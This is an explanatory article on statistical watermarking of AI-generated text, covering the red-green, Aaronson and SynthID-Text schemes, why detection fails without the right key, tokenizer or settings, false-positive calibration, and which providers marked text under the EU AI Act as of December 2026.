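# Watermark detection of AI text when the watermark is unknown or absent

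## How a text watermark is made and read

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the provider of an AI language model puts into the model's choice of words. A matching detector that has the secret value used to create the pattern can find it and calculate how likely a pattern that strong is to occur by chance. Google watermarks text from its Gemini chatbot, and Anthropic has watermarked text from new Claude models since August 2026.

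Teachers and editors often want to know whether a person wrote an essay or article, but a detector's failure to find a watermark does not settle that. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research institute, notes that Google's detector will not flag an essay from ChatGPT, because it searches for a mark left by Google's products and a couple of others. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) likewise warns that a check for the company's own mark "doesn't confirm whether the text was human-written". Both warnings follow from how a provider makes a mark and how a detector reads it.

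### Tokens, sampling and entropy

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Raschka (2026), in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, shows the phrase "The capital of Germany is" turning into five numbers, one per token: 785, 6722, 315, 9856, 374. The model uses these numbers to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The GPT models of 2022 had vocabularies of about 100,000 tokens, according to *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on watermarking at OpenAI.

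The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and starts again. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token. Above zero, the same prompt usually gives different text on different runs. The watermarks that Google and Anthropic use change how the token is drawn without changing the trained network.

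How much freedom the draw has depends on the sentence. In Anthropic's example, "The weather today was cold and…" could continue with "overcast" or "grey", but after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…" only "Mathematica" is right. This freedom is called entropy. It is high when many tokens are about equally likely and close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability. A watermark needs some entropy because it works by deciding between plausible tokens. Aaronson gave the example of asking a model for the first 200 prime numbers in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), a task that leaves the model little choice beyond spacing and formatting.

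Entropy depends on the model as well as the subject. Dathathri, See and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) note in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* that larger or more advanced models tend to have lower entropy, and that training on human feedback can reduce it further. Results from a small 2023 model may therefore overstate how well the same scheme works on a current one.

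### The red-green scheme

The easiest scheme to follow by hand is the one that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed. "Scheme" here means the algorithm that puts the mark in and defines how to read it. The key is a separate thing, a secret value that determines which tokens the scheme favours at each point. In its simplest keyed form the scheme does the following before each new token:

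1. It combines the key with the preceding token and computes a number from the pair. The number looks random, but the same pair always gives the same number.
2. It uses that number to divide the vocabulary into a green list, containing a share γ (gamma) of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. It adds a fixed bonus δ (delta) to the logit of every green token.
4. It converts the logits into probabilities and samples as usual.

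The green and red lists change at every step. "Grey" may be green after "and" but red after "was", so a watermarked text does not overuse a few particular words. Over many tokens, however, it contains more green tokens than expected by chance.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues began with a cruder version that banned red tokens. This makes detection very easy but the text worse: if "Obama" happens to be red after "Barack", the model cannot write the name. The bonus avoids most of this damage because it mainly affects choices where the model has more than one likely token. With δ = 2, it multiplies a green token's weight by e², about 7.4. If "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 50% and only "grey" is green, the probability of "grey" rises to 88%. But if a red token starts with 99% and green tokens share the remaining 1%, the red token still comes out 93% of the time.

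Reading the mark takes neither the prompt nor the model. The detector goes through the text, recomputes the green list at each position from the key and the preceding token, and checks whether the token that follows is on it. A writer with no knowledge of the lists will hit green at about the rate γ. The detector compares the actual count with that expectation:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens and T is the length of the text in tokens. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, so z is the surplus in standard deviations.

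An unmarked text of T = 400 tokens, with γ = 0.5, would contain about 200 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. If the detector counts G = 260 green tokens, then z = 60/10 = 6.0. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the detection threshold at z = 4, or 240 green tokens for a text of this length. Under their assumptions, about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would reach this threshold, and about one in a billion would reach z = 6.

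The z-score depends heavily on the length of the text. In the example, 65% of the tokens are green. In a 100-token text, the same share is 65 green tokens where chance would give 50, and z is only 3.0, below the threshold. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, use this count as an illustration and put the probability of such a result by chance at roughly one in a thousand. A text that is 65% green needs about 178 tokens to reach z = 4.

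A high z is evidence against the hypothesis under test, which Fernandez and colleagues word as "not watermarked with this specific scheme". Human writing fits that description, as does the output of a model whose provider applies no watermark. Text marked with the same scheme under another key will normally look the same to this detector, because its green lists are unrelated to the ones the detector recomputes, so z should be close to zero. A low z is consistent with all of these cases, and also with text marked under this detector's key that had too little entropy or too few tokens for the watermark to show.

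The probabilities attached to z assume that each token's colour is independent of the others, which is not quite true in ordinary language. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name thirty times gains thirty green tokens from one random assignment. To correct for this, Kirchenbauer and colleagues count each repeated sequence once. Fernandez and colleagues found that this may not be enough, because a key can by chance favour phrases that are common in the language. They tried 50 keys, kept those whose scores on unmarked text came closest to the theory, and then checked them on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. A provider that skips this step knows only the theoretical false alarm rate, which may differ from the actual one.

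### Schemes that leave the probabilities unchanged on average

The red-green bonus alters the model's probabilities, and a larger bonus makes the watermark easier to detect but somewhat lowers the quality of the text. In autumn 2022, while at OpenAI, Aaronson had worked out a way to avoid this trade-off, in which the software gets its randomness from the key. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly that uses the digits of pi in place of dice. The players notice no difference, but someone who knows pi can check afterwards whether the moves match.

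Under Aaronson's rule, the software computes a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate token, using the key, the few preceding tokens and the candidate itself. It then picks the token with the largest score r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. An unlikely token has a large exponent, which greatly lowers its score, so the software picks it only when its r is very close to 1. For example, suppose one token has p = 0.9 and r = 0.6, for a score of about 0.57, and the only other candidate has p = 0.1. The software picks the second token if its r is 0.95, which gives 0.60, but not if its r is 0.90, which gives 0.35.

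To anyone without the key, each token still comes up with probability exactly p. The token with the largest r^(1/p) is also the one with the smallest −ln(r)/p. When r is uniformly random, −ln(r) is distributed like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate 1, and dividing by p gives the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p. The chosen token is the one whose event happens first. The chance of that is the token's rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which equals p because the probabilities add up to 1.

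The detector has the text and the key, from which it can recompute each r. It doesn't need p, which it could not recompute without the prompt. It adds up ln(1/(1−r)) over the text. In unmarked text each token contributes 1 on average, so 400 tokens score about 400, with a standard deviation of 20. If every token in a marked text was an even choice between two candidates, the chosen token is the one with the larger r. The average contribution then rises to 1.5 and the score to about 600, which is ten standard deviations above chance. If only one token in ten offered such a choice and the rest offered none, the expected score would be 420, only one standard deviation above chance, and no sensible threshold would catch it. By Aaronson's theorem, the length required grows with the inverse square of the average entropy, so text with a tenth of the entropy needs a hundred times as many tokens.

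In this scheme, the key and the text so far entirely determine the choice, so the same prompt always produces the same answer, and a repeated phrase can trap the model in a loop. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes this practical flaw and proposes a variant that switches at random between two keys to restore some variety.

SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind scheme described by Dathathri and colleagues, keeps some true randomness by choosing each token through a knockout tournament. A hash of the key and the preceding tokens (four in the published experiments) seeds a set of scoring functions, and each function gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. In a three-round tournament, the software draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them at random. The candidate in each pair with the higher score under the first function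 advances, and the software breaks ties at random. The second function decides the next round between the four winners, the third decides the final, and the winner becomes the next token. Most of the published experiments used 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that size would need about a billion draws, but software can instead compute its effect on the probabilities directly.

Marked text therefore contains more tokens with a score of 1 than chance would produce. The simplest detector for SynthID-Text averages all the scores in the text, one per round for each token, and compares the average with the 0.5 expected by chance. More rounds give more evidence per token, but with diminishing returns, because each round uses up some of the available entropy.

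SynthID-Text leaves the probabilities unchanged on average only if each match has exactly two competitors. If a word has probability p, both draws in a match are that word with probability p², and it then always wins. Exactly one draw is that word with probability 2p(1−p), and it wins half of those matches, because the scores are random to anyone without the key. The total is p² + p(1−p), which is p. With three competitors, the total is no longer always p. When two of the three draws are the same word, it should win two times in three, but both copies carry the same score, so it wins only 7 times in 12. A word with a probability of 0.9 then drops to about 0.88. Dathathri and colleagues offer the version with more competitors as an option for providers who want a stronger mark and will accept some loss of quality.

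That argument covers one token at a time. Over a whole answer, the same four-token sequence may recur and produce the same scores, so the scheme would keep favouring the same word. Repeated-context masking prevents this by sampling the next token without the watermark whenever the sequence has already served as context. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the two theorems involved. Two-competitor tournaments preserve the probability of each token for any number of rounds, and masking extends that guarantee to a complete response. Both guarantees are averages over keys. With one fixed key, a given context favours particular words every time it occurs, and someone who asks for many answers to the same prompt may get less variety than without the watermark.

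Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, but *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) notes that the company has not disclosed the context length, key handling or masking rules for Claude. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm that the theorems' conditions hold for Claude. Google tested the watermark's effect on quality directly in Gemini by comparing user ratings of about 20 million marked and unmarked responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01%, well within chance. These ratings are a crude measure of quality, but an effect that readers cared about would probably have shown up in a sample that size.

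### Two kinds of error

A watermark detector's false positive rate is the share of texts without the watermark that it reports as marked, and its detection rate is the share of texts generated with the watermark that it reports as marked. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but also lowers the detection rate. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested a weak bonus (δ = 1) on texts of about 200 tokens, raising the threshold from z = 4 to z = 5 cut the detection rate from 77% to 50%.

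With δ = 2 and a z threshold of 4, the detector caught 98.4% of marked texts. Most of the texts it missed were low-entropy passages. A hockey report full of templated dates and times reached only z = 2.4, and a newspaper interview that the model had reproduced almost word for word scored −1.1. These results are for OPT-1.3B, a small model even in its day, and can't be assumed to hold in other settings. Sander and colleagues tested their newer scheme on GPT-OSS-20B, a more recent open model from OpenAI, using answers in five languages that averaged about 150 tokens. They detected 63.3% of marked answers at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The two experiments differ in model, text length, scheme and permitted false positive rate, so the gap between their detection rates is little evidence of which scheme is better.

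When a detector finds no watermark in an essay from a chatbot that doesn't add one, it is correct, so the result is neither a false positive nor a false negative. A teacher who takes that result to mean that a student wrote the essay will still be wrong, and lowering either error rate would not prevent this mistake.

Teachers are often thinking of a passive detector, such as Pangram or GPTZero, which judges from style or statistics whether text is AI-written and doesn't look for a watermark. Anthropic mentions two of the habits that such tools can pick up, frequent use of the word "quietly" and sentences of the form "this isn't [X], it's [Y]". A passive detector can flag text from a provider that doesn't watermark its output, though Dathathri and colleagues call the performance of such systems inconsistent. It also has no known probability model like the coin toss behind z, so its false positive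 rate has to be estimated by testing it on sample texts.

Signed file metadata is different from a watermark, though people confuse the two often enough that the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* corrects the mistake. Under the C2PA standard, software attaches a cryptographically signed note to a file, recording for instance that Claude produced or processed it. Checking the signature involves no statistics and works however short or predictable the content is. However, the note is stored alongside the content, and although it is secure against forgery, it is easy to strip, as the same group concedes in *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials*. A student who pastes text from a signed file into a new document leaves the note behind, while a watermark in the wording is copied with the text.

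## What a detector must know to find a watermark

A detector can find a watermark only by repeating the provider's calculation. It needs the right scheme, key and tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens and numbers them), the number of preceding tokens used in the calculation, and a suitable rule for turning the results into a score. *ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) proposes a watermark whose "key" is a line listing the construction, text encoding, random function and context width, followed by the secret itself. Providers of other watermarks may store these settings elsewhere, but their detectors still need them.

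### The wrong key

A checker might test the 400-token passage from the previous section, which has 260 green tokens and a z-score of 6.0, with everything right except the key. The token colours come from a hash function, which scrambles the key and the token numbers together. Sander and colleagues use one that multiplies each number by a large prime, adds the products and mixes the bits of the sum. With a different key, the hash function gives a different result, and therefore a different green list, at every position.

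Suppose 260 of a passage's 400 tokens are green under the right key. Under a wrong key, about half of those 260 and half of the other 140 will be green, or 130 plus 70. The expected total is 200, the same as chance, with a standard deviation near 10. About 19 in 20 wrong keys would give a z between −2 and 2, as would 19 in 20 unmarked passages. The detector therefore cannot distinguish unmarked text from text with an unknown watermark. Longer texts don't help. At 40,000 tokens with the same share of green, the right key would give z = 60, but a wrong key would still give a value near zero.

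A checker can also hold only part of a key. In the two-key scheme of Sander and colleagues, the second key decides 10% of the tokens by default. The idealised text from the previous section scored 600, against 400 expected by chance. A checker with only the first key would expect a score of about 580, which is still overwhelming evidence. With only the second key, the expected score would be 420, which is one standard deviation above chance, and the checker would not detect the watermark.

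### The wrong tokenizer or settings

Tokenizers differ between model families. Of the six that Wang and Li compare, one keeps "watermark" whole, four split it into two tokens and one splits it into three. All six keep "model" as a single token, but each assigns it a different number, from 1421 to 2746. The hash function works on these numbers, so it gives unrelated results even where the tokenizers split the text in the same places.

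Wang and Li measured how a wrong tokenizer affects detection, using texts of about 200 tokens from three small models and thresholds that 1% of human texts exceeded. With the right tokenizer, the red-green detector caught 99.6% of marked texts and the SynthID-Text detector caught all of them. With a wrong one, detection averaged between 1.3% and 1.7% for red-green and 0.6% for SynthID-Text. Flagging 1% of texts at random would have worked about as well. The near-perfect rates may not carry over to larger models with lower entropy, but detection with a wrong tokenizer should still fail, because the failure comes from the hash function and not from the model.

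Schemes that mark whole sentences have a similar weakness because they rely on an embedding model, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. When Wang and Li replaced that model with another, average detection rates for four such schemes fell from above 90% to between 4% and 9%.

Their own scheme avoids the tokenizer by computing the watermark on bytes, the numerical codes computers use to store characters. With this scheme, one detector caught 99.5% of texts from all three models. The scheme works across companies only if they all adopt it and share a key, and a leak of that key would expose every participant's watermark.

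Even the right tokenizer sometimes splits a finished text into different tokens from the ones the model generated. *Look It Up* (2026) cites measurements by Yan and Murawaki on Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023. Fewer than 0.3% of tokens typically changed, but 33.6% of 200-token texts contained at least one change. These changes make a detector that counts green tokens lose a few scores. The damage is much worse for a scheme that stores a message at one bit per token, because an extra token shifts every later bit.

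The detector must hash the same number of preceding tokens as the provider, for the same reason that it must use the same key. If the provider hashed four and the detector hashes three, the inputs differ at every position and z falls to around zero. Even when both use four, replacing one token spoils the calculation for that token and the next four. If an editor randomly replaces 30% of the tokens, the probability that a given token and its context remain unchanged is 0.7² = 49% when the context is one token, but only 0.7⁵ = 17% when it is four. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) tested 30% replacement on a red-green watermark with a strong bonus (δ = 3), allowing one false positive in 100,000. The detection rate fell from 77% to 30% with one preceding token and from 76% to 3% with four.

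Testing for the wrong scheme can produce a score far below the level expected by chance. In the notation of Sander and colleagues, red-green and Aaronson's scheme both give each candidate token a keyed number between 0 and 1. Red-green calls the token green if the number is below γ, while Aaronson's rule favours tokens with high numbers. Suppose a checker has the right key and hash function but runs the red-green test, with γ = 0.5, on a text marked by Aaronson's rule. If every token was an even choice between two candidates, the chosen token has the higher of two random numbers, which is below 0.5 only a quarter of the time. The checker would count about 100 green tokens in 400, giving a z of about −10. A test that flags only high scores would report no watermark, even though chance alone would almost never produce a score this low.

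Changing the scoring rule does less harm, provided that the rule uses the right keyed numbers and tests for a shift in the right direction. Wang and Li scored the same marked texts by averaging the keyed numbers and by counting how many exceeded a cut-off. Counting lowered the detection rate by 0 to 3.9 percentage points. Sander and colleagues improved detection much more by giving extra weight to high-entropy tokens, where the model had several plausible options. They report strength as a p-value, the probability that a text without the mark would score at least as high. Estimating entropy with the 27-billion-parameter generator improved the median p-value from about 1 in 60,000 to about 1 in 160 million. Estimating it with a 0.8-billion-parameter model improved the median to about 1 in 1.6 million.

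### What the null hypothesis covers

A statistical test measures evidence against a starting assumption, called the null hypothesis. In *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models*, Bahri and Wieting (2024) define theirs as the text not being "watermarked with our scheme and secret key". In the calculation, this means the wording is independent of the key, meaning that the person or model that wrote the text neither used the key's numbers nor copied text generated with them.

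The null hypothesis that a text is independent of the watermark key is different from the claim that a human wrote it. Unmarked AI text also satisfies the null hypothesis, and a person who works three paragraphs of Claude's prose into their own essay produces wording that partly depends on Anthropic's key. In 2023, Fernandez and colleagues blurred this distinction by calling the null hypothesis "the text is natural", which they defined as written by a human or generated without a watermark. Text marked under another company's key doesn't fit that definition, but the test treats it like any other text that is independent of the key.

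Google and Anthropic both use versions of SynthID-Text, but sharing a scheme does not let either company detect the other's watermark. Anthropic explains that its key cannot identify text from a different AI, because that AI would have another key and possibly another method.

Human text with many repeated phrases can cause the opposite error, in which the detector rejects a true null hypothesis. For example, a 400-token list might consist of 40 different pairs of neighbouring tokens, each occurring ten times. With one preceding token and γ = 0.5, the key produces only 40 independent green-or-red results, and the detector counts each one ten times. To reach the threshold of z = 4, or 240 green tokens, at least 24 of the 40 results must be green. That happens about 13% of the time, whereas the formula gives a probability of 3 in 100,000. Fernandez and colleagues found a real example in a short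 encyclopaedia-style entry on a genus of insects, followed by a long run of repeated formatting tokens. The text had no watermark, but its p-value was 10⁻²¹, which taken at face value would be near-certain proof of one.

### Theoretical and measured false positive rates

Until 2023, researchers had checked false positive rates on only about 500 unmarked texts, too few to measure rare errors. Fernandez and colleagues tested 100,000 passages of 256 tokens from Wikipedia in several languages with ten keys each, which gave a million results for every setting. False positive rates were much higher than the theoretical rates for both the red-green scheme and Aaronson's. Using more preceding tokens as context narrowed the gap, because longer sequences repeat less often. But a provider would have needed far more than eight preceding tokens to close it, which would have made the watermark much less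 robust to edits.

Fernandez and colleagues traced the excess to the repetition just described and to the bell curve that detectors used to convert z into a probability, which is a poor approximation for short texts and very small probabilities. For example, with γ = 0.25 and only 16 tokens, a score of z = 4 requires 11 green tokens. The exact binomial probability of at least 11 is about 3 in 10,000, nine times what the bell curve gives. They switched to exact formulas and scored each combination of context and token only once. The measured rates then matched the theory, except for a slight excess when the scheme used no preceding tokens.

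Newer measurements suggest that these corrections work. Sander and colleagues tested a million Wikipedia passages in 2026 and found no false-positive rate above the nominal one. Wang and Li scored human text from five collections under five keys each. When they counted repeats only once, between 1.9% and 2.4% of results exceeded z = 2, close to the theoretical 2.28%. When they counted every occurrence, 4.0% of German results and 5.1% of Chinese results did. The excess was proportionally larger at higher thresholds, with 0.48% of the Chinese results exceeding z = 4, about 150 times the theoretical rate. A detector that counts every occurrence can therefore look reliable on English text but be badly wrong in another language.

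A low average false positive rate across many keys doesn't guarantee a low rate for a particular key. *AutoMark* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026) illustrates this with a deliberately bad scheme. The key sorts the vocabulary into 100 classes, and the detector flags any text whose last token belongs to the first class. Averaged over all keys, the false positive rate is 1%. But about one key in a hundred puts the full stop in the first class, and a provider using such a key would flag most human writing.

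Gloaguen and colleagues therefore add a second requirement: for any given body of text, only a small share of keys, for example 5%, may have a false positive rate above the stated one. The configurations of SynthID-Text and Aaronson's scheme that they tested failed this check, though they say this inflated the schemes' robustness scores only slightly. They did not test the keys that Google and Anthropic actually use, which outsiders cannot test.

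A provider can meet the stricter requirement by multiplying every p-value by 20. To flag a text at the 1% level, the detector then needs an original p-value of 0.05% or lower. If more than one key in 20 had a false positive rate above 1% under this rule, those keys alone would push the average rate across keys above 0.05%, which the original test rules out. The lower threshold also makes the detector miss more watermarked text. In the same project, AI agents designed new watermarks, and the agents running on GPT-6 Astra chose provable guarantees of this kind. For their best designs, loosening the threshold until they only just passed the empirical check raised detection of paraphrased text by 13 to 15 percentage points.

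*ChainMark* (2026) instead recommends running the detector on unmarked text from the same model or subject area and resetting the threshold from the mean and spread of the scores. Wang and Li's German scores, with every repeat counted, had a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1.14 instead of 0 and 1, so a threshold of z = 2 should move to about 2.3. For very low false positive rates, *ChainMark* advises reading the threshold directly off the observed scores, because extreme values are somewhat more common than a bell curve predicts. To verify a rate of one in 10,000, a provider needs several times 10,000 unmarked texts, and the result is established only for the key and kind of writing tested.

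### The trained detectors of SynthID-Text

Measurement matters most for detectors that have no exact formula. Besides the simple average described earlier, Google DeepMind proposed a trained detector for SynthID-Text. It first uses the key, tokenizer and context length to recompute the 0s and 1s that each token received in the tournament. A small statistical model, fitted to examples of marked and unmarked text, then converts those scores into a probability that the text is marked.

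A wrong key makes the first stage's scores random, so the second stage receives the same kind of input as it would from unmarked text. The second stage is also limited because it learns how far the scores in each round tend to rise in marked text. That rise depends on the language model's entropy, which varies with the model, language, subject and sampling settings. A new key requires at least a new check of the false positive rate, because the second stage may have learned quirks of the old key.

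Sander and colleagues report that the trained detector became much worse on text unlike its training examples, and they object that it offers no guaranteed false positive rate. However, they were promoting a rival scheme and could not reproduce Google's results with their own version, so their experience is weak evidence about the detector Google runs. Their objection about guarantees is sound, but setting the threshold on a large sample of unmarked text partly addresses it. The probability needs more care because, as Bahri and Wieting point out, this type of calculation requires an assumption about how common marked text is, and a bad assumption can make the answer badly wrong.

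### Trying many keys

A checker who doesn't know where a text came from may want to try every available key, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 1% false positive rate, 20 independent tests on an unmarked text have an 18% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99²⁰). The same problem arises when someone runs an essay through 20 companies' detectors and considers only the one that reports a watermark.

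The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted rate by the number of tests. Each test here is then allowed 1%/20 = 0.05%, which keeps the total risk at or below 1% even if the tests are not independent. For a 400-token text with γ = 0.5, the threshold rises from 224 green tokens to 233. A text that is 65% green needs about 121 tokens to reach the threshold, up from 61. The checker can apply the correction only if the detectors report scores or p-values, because the threshold can't be tightened on a tool that only answers yes or no at a fixed 1%.

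Wang and Li saw this inflation when they tried six tokenizers because they did not know which one had produced a text. With a false-positive rate of 1% per test, the search flagged 5.8% of human texts for both red-green and SynthID-Text, almost exactly the 5.85% expected from independent tests. The correction fixes the false alarms, but it cannot help with a tokenizer or key that is missing from the list, so negative results for every listed key do not rule out a watermark made with another one.

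Providers run into the same problem if they use several keys. Rotating keys makes a model's answers more varied, but Bahri and Wieting note that the detector must then test each key in the set. Gloaguen and colleagues examined designs that draw one key per request and found that the gain in text quality levelled off at around 32 keys, while resistance to editing kept falling as more keys were added.

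The number of keys to test becomes much larger if every user has a separate key, so that a mark could reveal whose account produced a text. Anthropic says that its watermark carries no such information. If a detector tests the keys of 10,000 users and the best match has a p-value of one in a million, the chance that at least one key would match an unmarked text that well is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) shows that if a provider keeps the rate of missed marked texts fixed, false positives increase as the number of users grows or the texts get shorter. If it keeps the false positive rate fixed instead, it identifies fewer texts. In simulations by Fernandez and colleagues that allowed one false positive per million, the share of red-green texts traced to the right user fell from 69% with ten users to 55% with 10,000.

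## Which AI text carries a watermark, and who can check it

Nobody can run a watermark detector without the key, so outsiders depend on the company behind the model to add the watermark, disclose it, and provide a way to test for it. A company can watermark text without saying so, or disclose a watermark that outsiders can't check, though news reports often treat the three steps as one.

Google watermarks text from its Gemini API, the service through which other companies' software uses the model, but it initially told developers otherwise. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a respondent first answered no. After checking with the team, the same respondent posted a correction saying that text from the API does carry the mark, as does text from Google AI Studio and Antigravity, two of Google's tools for developers. Anyone who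 relied on the first answer was publishing marked text without knowing it.

Stellman points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (2026) that the public knows about Claude's watermark but mostly can't check for it.

An announced mark may also not be running yet. On 12 August 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* that Anthropic had begun to mark the text its models generate. Two days later, Anthropic wrote that "future Claude models" would mark their text and that older ones would follow over the coming months. Anyone who tested text from an existing Claude model that week was therefore probably testing unmarked text.

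### The position in December 2026

| Provider | Text that carries a mark | Default or opt-in | Scheme | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini app and website, Gemini API, AI Studio, Antigravity | Default, no regional limit stated | SynthID-Text, published with code | No public tool |
| Anthropic | 19 Claude models, including through cloud partners | Default, worldwide | A version of SynthID-Text, settings unpublished | Approved organisations and some business customers |
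| OpenAI (ChatGPT, Codex) | "Eligible" text, in a gradual rollout announced on 5 October | Default, EU only | textGrain, open-source release planned | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| OpenAI (API) | Selected models | Opt-in, worldwide | textGrain | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, xAI, Chinese developers | Unconfirmed for their own models | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

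Google has been marking text the longest. It extended SynthID from other media to text in May 2024, according to PPC Land. When the scheme appeared in *Nature* that October, The Decoder reported that Google had built it into the Gemini app and website and had released the code. Google publicises totals only for other media, which had reached more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio by May 2026.

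Google's public detector does not accept text either. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced on 7 October that anyone could now use the SynthID Detector website, which Google had previously limited to selected testers. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, lists the 20 file formats it accepts: 11 for images, three for video and six for audio. A teacher cannot paste in an essay, and uploading a screenshot of one would not help, because the detector would search the pixels for a watermark and ignore the wording. Google had included text when it announced the limited version in May 2025, so leaving it out looks like a decision rather than a technical limitation. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes checks inside Gemini, Search and Chrome, which are also for images, video and audio.

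According to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026), the website covers Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to come. The list includes OpenAI because it puts SynthID watermarks in its images. OpenAI uses its own watermark for text, so Google's detector could not find it even if the detector accepted text.

Anthropic quickly extended its text watermark to more models during the autumn. On 1 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* that both models carried the watermark from launch. By 3 December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including Claude Opus 3, from 2024. The watermark applies in the chat app, the coding tools and the API, and when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

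Text that a listed model wrote before Anthropic added the watermark is unmarked. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, produced unmarked text in the spring of 2026. A checker therefore needs to know both the model and the date of the text, and often knows neither.

Anthropic also warns that the mark may be unreliable on six of the older models when a developer changes the temperature or two related settings, top_p and top_k, which restrict sampling to the most likely tokens. These settings reduce or reshape the choices available to the watermark, and at a temperature of zero the key has no effect on which token is chosen. A developer could therefore weaken the mark on these models by accident or on purpose.

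Anthropic offers its text detector in a private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply, as can some businesses that must verify marks on their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access. Anyone can use Anthropic's *Check if content is made with Claude*, but it looks for signed metadata in files, so it cannot check a pasted paragraph. Every's *Claude's Text Watermark, Explained* notes that Anthropic has not published the text detector's scoring thresholds, so even people with access must take part of it on trust.

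OpenAI took a narrower approach with its own text watermark, textGrain, which it introduced on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) gives the fullest account. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex would start marking eligible text in the EU "over the coming weeks". *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* (Sharma, 2026) adds that this covers every subscription plan. API customers in any country could turn the watermark on for selected models from the day of the announcement, but it is off by default. OpenAI was also working with cloud companies to offer it through their services.

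That announcement describes what OpenAI planned in October, but a checker needs more information. OpenAI did not explain what makes text eligible or name the API models, and it rolled the mark out gradually. ChatGPT text written for a user in Toronto or Nairobi has no mark by default. Text for a user in Paris probably has one by December, but even OpenAI's own detector could not distinguish heavily edited marked text from ineligible text.

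The detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, and it doesn't reveal the user or the conversation. OpenAI decides case by case which researchers and expert organisations may use it. But the company has published a technical report on the watermarking scheme, has promised to add to it, and plans to release the technology as open source.

A checker should treat it as unknown whether Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, xAI and the large Chinese developers watermark their text. Anthropic counts around 190 signatories to the EU's code on marking AI content, and any of these developers that sells a text generator in the EU has a legal duty to mark its output, whether or not it signed. But a signature, a legal duty or a company's research is weak evidence that a particular product already carries a mark. For example, researchers at Meta developed the TextSeal scheme (Sander and colleagues),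 but that does not establish that Meta's assistant uses it.

A product's name can mislead people about whose watermark its text carries. For example, Claude text obtained through Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for business customers, carries Anthropic's watermark. Text from an OpenAI model on a Microsoft service may or may not carry OpenAI's watermark, depending on arrangements that OpenAI was still making in October. Neither fact establishes whether Microsoft watermarks text from the models it trains itself. If a company does not mention a watermark, its text may still carry one, as the Gemini API case shows.

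### What the law requires

Much of this activity in 2026 is due to Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, which obliges providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as is technically feasible, allowing for cost and for the limits of each kind of content. This qualification loosens the requirement more for text than for other media. The duty does not apply where a system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the user's input.

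Stanciuc separates this duty on providers, to make the output recognisable to a machine, from the duty on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system to create and publish content. Deployers have to tell human readers in certain cases that content is AI-generated, which an invisible watermark does not do. One such case is when a deployer publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest and no person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility.

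The marking rule took effect on 2 August 2026. The Apache Software Foundation's *EU AI Act and copyright* notes that the Act's AI Office gained enforcement powers the same day and that providers have a transition period for marking. New systems have to comply from launch, while those already on the market had until 2 December 2026. Anthropic therefore marked new models from the start and added older ones by the beginning of December.

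The details are in the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which companies signed in July 2026. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. OpenAI contributed to the Code and supported it. Anthropic signed as a provider of both models and systems. Anthropic says it is marking older models and opening its detector to the groups listed above because of its commitments under the Code.

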